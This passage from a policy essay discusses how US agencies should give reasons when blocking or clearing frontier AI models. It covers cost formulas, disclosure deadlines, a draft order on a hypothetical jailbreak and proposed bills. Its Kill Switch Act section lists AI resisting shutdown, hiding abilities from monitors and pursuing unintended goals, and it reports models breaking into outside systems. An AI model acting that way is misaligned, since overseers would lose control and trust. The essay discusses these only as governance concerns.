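| Cost of the block | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result | The block costs $80 million more than it saves | The block saves $20 million more than it costs |

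Heron is equally dangerous in both columns, and only the competition differs. On this test, a block is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) > *C*

where *p* is the monthly chance of an attack, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of attacks that other models would enable and *C* is the monthly cost of the block. With these figures, the answer changes when *s* passes 50%. If *s* is 90%, the chance of an attack would have to be above 10% a month, five times the original estimate, to justify a block. An agency that has studied Heron thoroughly but never looked at its competitors may therefore have missed the most important number.

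Nobody can measure *s* exactly, so the agency should give a range. If officials estimate *s* at between 30% and 60%, the block averts between $80 million and $140 million in harm, and they should admit that this calculation doesn't settle whether the block is justified.

The sum also treats a small chance of a $10 billion attack as equal to a certain loss of $200 million, though many governments would pay extra to avoid a disaster. It leaves out the patients who might die. The $100 million may include lost sales but not the flaws defenders would have found and repaired with Heron's help. If that benefit is large enough, blocking Heron could lead to more attacks than it prevents.

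An agency that assesses one model at a time can badly underestimate what blocking would achieve. If Heron and Osprey are equally useful for attacking hospitals and equally easy to misuse, attackers can replace either with the other. Blocking only one averts nothing, so the agency would clear both, even though blocking both might avert nearly the whole loss. Officials should therefore estimate the loss averted by blocking the group as well as by blocking each model.

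Comparisons can also weaken safety, since a developer might spend less on safeguards if it could escape a block by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. The non-profit FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If the agency clears Heron because Osprey is just as dangerous, it should also say what it plans to do about Osprey.

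### Narrower measures and similar models

Before it blocks a model for everyone, the agency should list the milder measures it considered and explain why they would fail. CNAS suggests that the developer could first patch the jailbreak, improve its safeguards more generally or limit access to people whose identity it has checked. It also suggests that the government could help likely targets defend themselves. In Heron's case, that would mean helping hospitals patch their software.

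Officials sometimes write that no milder measure is available but don't name any they ruled out, and Judge Lin criticised the Pentagon for similar boilerplate. Officials may also choose a measure, like the June restriction on foreign users, that is narrow in its wording but not in practice.

The agency should then identify the other models that have the same dangerous property and say what it is doing about each. It has to compare the models under the same test conditions. If the testers jailbreak Heron but put the same request to Osprey without a jailbreak, Heron will look worse even if its safeguards are better. Fair comparisons are possible. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably, and Gray Swan has run the same misuse tests on 54 models.

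If the agency leaves a similar model available, it has to explain the difference. Sometimes the honest explanation will be that people have already downloaded the other model and nobody can recall it. That is uncomfortable because it penalizes the developer that kept control of its model. But if the agency gives this reason, Heron's developer can at least dispute whether a block is worthwhile while the other model stays in circulation.

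### Doubts, and an end date

The agency should say how confident it is in each finding. It might be sure that Heron wrote the attacks, fairly sure that no competitor could, and much less sure how soon criminals would try. A single phrase such as "may pose a risk" hides these differences. Admitting doubt can help an agency in court, though officials may worry that it will be used against them. The nuclear regulator in *Baltimore Gas* won partly because it had been open about what it didn't know.

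The developer also needs to know what would change the decision, in terms that someone can test. "Improve your safeguards" gives it no definite target, so the agency could instead write, "We will lift the order if independent testers spend 100 hours on Heron and get no working attack on hospital software." The agency can publish that standard without publishing the test tasks.

Every block should have an expiry date, because the facts behind it won't last. If a model is blocked because hospitals need three months to patch software flaws, the order shouldn't run much longer than that without a new decision. Without an expiry date, the developer has to prove that the facts have changed, even though the agency has most of the evidence. Officials should repeat the tests before they renew an order, or they may copy the old reasons. A clearance should also include a date and the model's version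 number.

### When the reasons are due

An agency that fears an attack within hours can't write all this before it acts. Two Supreme Court cases, neither about software, help show what it should say immediately and what can wait.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding from medical reports and other information that he was no longer disabled. He argued that it should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that a better one would prevent, and how much the better procedure would burden the government. Eldridge lost, but the agency had told him its provisional reasons and let him reply in writing before it stopped the payments.

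If the government withdraws a model that people already use, this test supports giving brief reasons at once and a fuller hearing later. Officials may not have time for a full hearing, but they can write a paragraph of reasons in a few minutes, and the developer may spot a mistake as soon as it reads them. A late correction would also help a developer less than it would have helped Eldridge, because he could have recovered all the missed payments, while a developer can't recover the weeks its model spent offline. The Court was reassured that doctors routinely produce medical reports to familiar standards, which isn't yet true of jailbreak tests.

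*T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015) is more specific about timing. Roswell, Georgia, refused to let T-Mobile build a phone mast. Its refusal letter gave no reasons. The city published detailed minutes of the council's meeting 26 days later, when T-Mobile had four days left to sue. The Court held that federal telecommunications law required the city to give reasons, which could be in a separate document but had to be provided at essentially the same time as the refusal. The city could delay the refusal if it needed more time to write them.

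The ruling interprets one statute, so it wouldn't bind an AI agency, but it shows that reasons can lose their value when they arrive late. If the government had taken as long as Roswell did, Anthropic would have received its reasons eight days after the June order ended.

Roswell could safely have waited, because an unbuilt mast harms nobody. An agency that has to switch off a dangerous model can't wait, so it needs a deadline after the order instead. Federal judges already work this way when they issue an emergency order without notice to the other side. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge has to write down why the harm would be irreparable and why there was no notice. The order lapses after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees. A similar timetable for AI models might look like this:

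| Deadline | What the agency does | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| When the order begins | Sends brief grounds that give the legal power, the feared harm, the report or test behind the order and what officials haven't yet checked | The order has no effect |
| Two working days later | Gives the developer the jailbreak and the test log, and hears its reply | The developer can ask a court to suspend the order |
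| Seven days after the order | Issues the full statement, with tests of competing models | The order lapses |
| Thirty days after the order | Repeats the tests and gives new reasons if it wants to continue | The order lapses |

Seven days is tight but probably realistic for one jailbreak. In June, Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on at least eight other models within 18 days while also building a new classifier. CAISI has a small staff, so Congress might allow one extra week if a named senior official explains in writing what is missing.

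Officials would object that a dangerous model could return to the market because somebody missed a deadline. The extra week should prevent most such accidents. If an order could continue without reasons, officials would have little motive to write any. Congress would also have to require new evidence for a second order, so that the agency couldn't issue the same one again on the eighth day. The deadlines should also run from any informal request to hold a model back.

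### Three versions for three kinds of reader

Some of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish, so the agency should write the statement in three layers. The public sees the first, the developer also sees a second with more technical detail, and reviewers such as a judge or an independent expert with security clearance see all three.

| | Public | Developer | Cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
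| Hospital tests | Heron wrote working attacks on 14 of 40 flaws | The test log, the tools and the number of attempts | All the tasks, including those the agency will use again |
| Jailbreak | Its severity score and whether the developer has fixed it | The prompt | The prompt, who reported it and every variation the testers tried |
| Other models | How many the agency tested, and the results | The names and results of models already on the market | Results for competitors' unreleased models |
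| Intelligence | That the agency also relied on secret evidence, and whether it strengthens the case | A gist | The intercepted message and the agency's doubts about it |

All three layers must give the same reasons and differ only in detail. Otherwise the agency could tell the public that it blocked Heron to protect hospitals and tell the judge that the real concern was a foreign spy. Officials should write the public layer as a complete explanation and then add to it. If they start from the secret version and black out whatever looks sensitive, the public may get fragments that make no sense.

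The public part of the statement should expand over time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers who report a jailbreak should keep the full prompt secret, but be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. An agency could follow the same rule. Meanwhile, it should privately warn other developers if the jailbreak also works on their models, or attackers may switch to those.

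### Draft reasons for an order like the one in June

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department could have sent Anthropic brief grounds such as these:

> "From tonight you need a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Amazon has reported a way past its safeguards, and we fear that foreign military intelligence could use it to reach Mythos's ability to attack software. We have not confirmed this or tested other models. You already have Amazon's report. Please reply by Tuesday. This order lapses on 19 June unless we give you full reasons by then."

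The table outlines the full reasons for continuing the block a week later and the reasons for lifting it on 30 June. Italics mark invented findings.

| | Blocking Fable 5, 19 June | Clearing Fable 5, 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power and threshold | We may require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will use an item. Its officers could open accounts through a friendly country. | We no longer consider this risk unacceptable. |
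| Capability | *Testers who did not know where the flaws were used Amazon's technique on 20 unpatched programs. Fable built working attacks on six.* | *We repeated the test with the new safeguards. Fable built none.* |
| Safeguards | *The technique usually worked by the second try.* | Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *We spent 150 hours on variations and found two minor bypasses.* |
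| Marginal risk | *Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 built no working attacks in the same test.* | *Fable with its safeguards now gives an attacker no more help than those models.* |
| Narrower measures | Anthropic cannot check nationality in real time, so everyone loses access. *Identity checks would take longer to build than a new classifier.* Mythos 5 stays available to vetted organisations. | *We considered limiting Fable to verified users, but this would reduce the risk very little.* |
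| Comparable models | *We are not restricting the three models above, because the technique unlocked no similar ability in them.* | We will use the same test for any model with Mythos's abilities. |
| Uncertainty | *We do not know whether an attacker has already used the technique.* | We have not tried every way past the safeguards, and this is not a finding that Fable is safe. |
| What would change the decision | *We will lift the order when Fable does no better in this test than the three comparison models.* | *We will act again if a new jailbreak lets Fable beat those models in the same test.* |
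| Expiry | 12 July, unless we repeat the tests and renew the order | This decision covers the current version. *We will review it by 30 September.* |

The department would have struggled to connect Amazon's report to the legal power in the first row. Unlike the real order, the draft also leaves Mythos 5 available to vetted organisations, because a way past Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos from them. If officials had been required to fill in the row on narrower measures, they might have noticed this before sending the letter.

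The blocking column supports a block only because of its invented test results. If the department's tests had matched Anthropic's, with weaker models doing everything that Fable did, the department would have had nothing to write under marginal risk. It would then have had to let the order lapse on 19 June or explain why the possibility of a more serious bypass was enough to keep Fable offline.

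## How proposed laws would require decisions to be justified

Congress could write many of these duties into law, and members of both parties have tried. None of the main bills appears to have passed by early December 2026, and members will have to reintroduce any that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January. Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly require the government to give a developer written reasons for restricting its model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials shut down a model while explaining the decision only to Congress. Other proposals would give the government access to models, or information about them, but no power to stop them.

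### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had criticised the restrictions on GPT-5.6, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two committees that day.

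The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. "Imminent" means present or impending. Heron might qualify if an attack could shut down intensive care in several hospitals at once.

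The secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, he must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, he must explain why in writing when he serves the order. Even a provisional order must state its preliminary basis, describe what creates the risk "with reasonable particularity", and set out the criteria for lifting it and any fix that would work.

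A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the secretary has to issue a final order with a written statement of the factual basis and his main reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The secretary must hand over all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer can also ask him at any time to lift the order. He must answer within 14 days and give his reasons in writing.

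If this bill had governed the June order, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic on 12 June what it would take to get its models back. Congress would have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days, so four of its members would not have had to write to ask for a copy. The hearing would have been less useful, because even if Anthropic had applied for one on the evening of 12 June, Lutnick could have taken until 12 July to rule, and the actual order ended on 30 June.

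The public would have learned less than Anthropic would have. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and must justify any redactions, but doesn't have to publish provisional orders. An order as short as the one in June would have ended while still provisional, so the secretary would have had to publish the reasons for lifting it but not for imposing it.

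### Ways round the FRONTIER Act

If the secretary has published methods for assessing a risk, he has to apply them before making a finding and attach the results to it. The bill doesn't require him to publish any methods, which gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish them.

The bill also treats marginal risk oddly. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a separate exclusion covers information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers, which was Anthropic's main defence in June. It could still argue that help from a competitor's public chatbot is "publicly available", and a court would have to decide which phrase mattered more. This limit on the exclusion makes some sense, since the developers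 of two equally dangerous models could otherwise each point to the other. But the secretary should at least have to report how the models compare, and the bill doesn't tell him to compare them.

The sponsors have tried to stop officials from using other powers instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency section as the only way any federal actor, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which may include a phone call asking a company to wait. The developer could sue to stop such an action.

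Officials could avoid these requirements by claiming a smaller danger, for which they would have to give a developer almost no explanation. Lutnick's letter named foreign military intelligence, which could use a model without killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. He could probably have sent the same letter under ECRA, the export-control statute, with no more explanation than he gave. Anthropic would then have had to prove that he was acting in substantial part on a fear of catastrophe.

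### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The homeland security secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to take any of these steps.

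The secretary could do so only after a "covered incident". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
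- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The list does not include jailbreak reports or worrying test results, so the secretary could not have used this power in June based on the evidence Amazon supplied.

The secretary must report to Congress on the determination behind an order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require her to give the company written reasons. The company has 48 hours to ask her to reconsider, and the order stays in force while she does so. If she doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Penalties for disobeying the order can reach $20 million a day.

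The bill doesn't exempt these orders from the APA, so the judges would presumably apply the ordinary test and hold the secretary to the reasons she gave at the time. If she hadn't answered the company, she might have only her report to Congress to rely on, provided she had written it by then. The bill lets an agency give the company no reasons, but the agency could then lose in court because it gave none. Requiring the agency to send the company a page of reasons with the order would help both sides.

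The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that the bill would give CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier risk. It also objects that the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", although the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were being tested at the time. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model on the open internet is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that the exemption still applied. It would struggle to make that argument within 48 hours if nobody had told it how the secretary interpreted the phrase.

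### Access and disclosure without a power to block

In July, Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then have to share "relevant guidance" based on its tests, but developers could ignore it.

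This would produce an explanation but no decision, so Heron's developer would find out what worried the NSA and could still release the model. The bill would also set up a board of officials and outside experts, with security clearances, to work out which abilities pose a serious risk. The board could meet in private to discuss secrets, but it would have to announce its meetings and keep minutes. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA director applies a classified threshold.

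According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days, how disagreements over test results would be resolved, or how a company would take part in a classified review. A developer that fails to give access on time faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so if the NSA is slow, the fines could continue until the developer withdraws the model.

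On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide for access 45 days before release. The Republican Ted Cruz objected, and Warner said he would keep trying, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

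Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, put the duty to explain on developers. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers would publish a risk assessment before or when they released a new model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Developers would also report serious incidents to CAISI, and auditors licensed by CAISI would check on developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A LessWrong analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the later FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart", but now with "a big stick attached", meaning the emergency power.

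The most ambitious and least settled plan is a bill that Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. It would let the government block models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms, which also include a legal duty for developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

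| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Warner's July bill | Senate talks | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Developer, after giving the NSA access | Federal government | Developer |
| Standard for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | None | "Unsafe", not yet defined | None |
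| Written findings | Factual basis and main reasons | Report on the determination | Guidance, but no findings | No published text | Developer's own risk assessment |
| Who sees them | Developer and Congress, and the public if the order becomes final | Congress | Developer | No published text | The public, with redactions |
| Timing | Preliminary basis with the order, full reasons within 45 days | No deadline for the report, five days to answer a petition | Access 21 days before release, no deadline for guidance | No published text | Before or at release |
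| Court review | Only after a final order, with a narrow exception | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | No blocking decision to review | Federal court | No blocking decision to review |
| Clearances | Reasons for lifting an order | None | None | No published text | None from the government |
| Last known step | In committee since July | Introduced in July | Introduced in July, and Cruz blocked Warner's later bill in September | Stalled in September | Sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act |

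None of the published bills would make officials explain why they took no action on a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the public a partial substitute by requiring each of the largest developers to hire a licensed, independent verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for its models' benefits to outweigh the catastrophic risk. The developer would publish the reports with redactions. Readers could learn why the verifier was satisfied with Osprey's developer, but not whether the government agreed.

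### What the different sides want

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the June order mainly because it thought export controls were the wrong tool. A cloud model has no serial number or warehouse to inspect, users can disguise their location, and an American can forward the answers to someone abroad. More detailed reasons from Lutnick would not have changed any of this. R Street also feared that any later administration could use the same power against a company it found inconvenient. Better reasons would still meet about half of R Street's case, because it evidently thinks procedure matters too. It complained that the department had published no criteria and given no notice, and it called for predictable rules.

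Developers mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic asked in June for a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and OpenAI objected to officials choosing its customers. Officials had just restricted both companies' products, so both have an obvious interest in rules that would restrain those officials. OpenAI also has an interest in the Senate draft because it would override state AI laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. The Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's policy proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and found them far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who should assess models. Without details on those last three points,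 an official would have little to put in a statement of reasons.

Leading companies have also proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. FINRA is private, but federal securities law requires it to give reasons when it disciplines a member or rejects an applicant. If Congress created a similar body for AI without that requirement, a committee that included a developer's competitors could block the developer's model without explaining why.

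On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, six companies signed an accord with President Trump without going through Congress. Under the reported terms, the companies accepted outside audits, but the government did not promise to explain its decisions in return, and developers gained no right to written findings.

Security officials now have most of the speed and privacy they want, as the June order and the private request to pause encryption research showed. The FRONTIER Act would leave them some of this freedom, because a provisional order could come without warning and stay unpublished.

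People who worry most about catastrophe object to strict procedures for a different reason. An article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), calls the summer's break-ins "warning shots" and argues for mandatory standards. On that view, a government that had to meet too high a standard of proof would always act too late, because the most convincing evidence that a model can cause a disaster comes only after it has caused one.

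### Who has to prove what

Suppose tests show that Heron can write a few attacks, but nobody can tell whether they would work on a real hospital's network. The government can explain this uncertainty clearly in its reasons, but the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Heron stays off the market if the developer has to prove that it is safe, and stays on if the government has to prove that it is dangerous.

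The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would move some of the burden to developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to take part in government testing before release. This condition is easier to meet than a requirement to pass the tests.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would need only a preliminary determination to stop Heron. At the hearing, he would have to produce "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define, but he could choose the officer who conducts it. If the developer then went to court, the burden would shift, and it would have to persuade a judge that the final order was arbitrary. Companies seldom manage that when an agency has made a technical prediction.

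The burden of proof in the FRONTIER Act seems unlikely to make blocking impossible. The secretary would have to prove that there is a risk of an attack, which is much easier than proving that one will happen. In the earlier cost example, blocking Heron could be worthwhile even though the chance of an attack was only 2% a month. A law that required proof that an attack was more likely than not would forbid that block. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and a 2% monthly chance of a $10 billion attack might well be enough, though the secretary would still need evidence for the 2%.

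The bill's harm threshold is a bigger obstacle to blocking a model. Because the bill counts only single incidents, a model that helped criminals carry out 20 separate attacks, each costing $100 million, would not be covered unless one attack hurt more than 50 people. Lowering that threshold would strengthen the power to block more than no longer requiring the secretary to prove his case.

### How much delay is tolerable

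During the 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear only claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The June order, which lasted 18 days, and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, which lasted 13, could both have begun and ended within that period. A developer that thought officials were punishing it for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, might have to wait for a final order before it could make that claim in court.

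The bill stops the secretary from issuing successive provisional orders on the same facts. But if officials behaved as they did in June, they could impose an order on a Friday, negotiate for six weeks and lift it before any judge had seen it. The developer would have preliminary reasons for the order but could not challenge them before an independent body.

Officials need to be able to act on incomplete evidence, and a judge who reopened the whole technical question on the first weekend might do real damage. Congress could instead limit the court to suspending a provisional order if the secretary had failed to serve the preliminary basis, or had served one that didn't address the legal test. An official with a real emergency could meet that requirement in a page, and a judge could check it in an afternoon. The full hearing could also come sooner than the 30 days the bill allows, since Anthropic's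 comparison of models in June took less time.

### Whether judges can weigh technical evidence

The FRONTIER Act would send challenges to the federal trial court in Washington, and the Kill Switch Act would send them straight to the appeals court there. Neither would require judges to run their own tests. The FRONTIER Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's "arbitrary, capricious" standard, so the court would examine whether the secretary's reasons followed from his evidence. Judges have reviewed agency decisions about airbags, nuclear waste and e-cigarettes in this way.

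The two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon suggest that judges can understand evidence about AI models when the company has been able to present its side. The courts reached opposite results, but they disagreed more about law and deference than about how Claude works.

Secret evidence would be harder for the courts, and the FRONTIER Act hardly deals with it. The secretary may black out sensitive passages before he publishes an order, and may send Congress a classified annex. But at the hearing he must give the developer "all information" he relied on, and the bill makes no exception for intelligence. Officials would almost certainly ask Congress for one. If Congress added one without safeguards, the secretary could base his whole case on evidence the developer never saw. Congress could instead require him to give the developer a summary and let lawyers with security clearance read the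 rest. As the bill stands, the secretary would have to either show Heron's developer the intercepted message or leave it out of his case.
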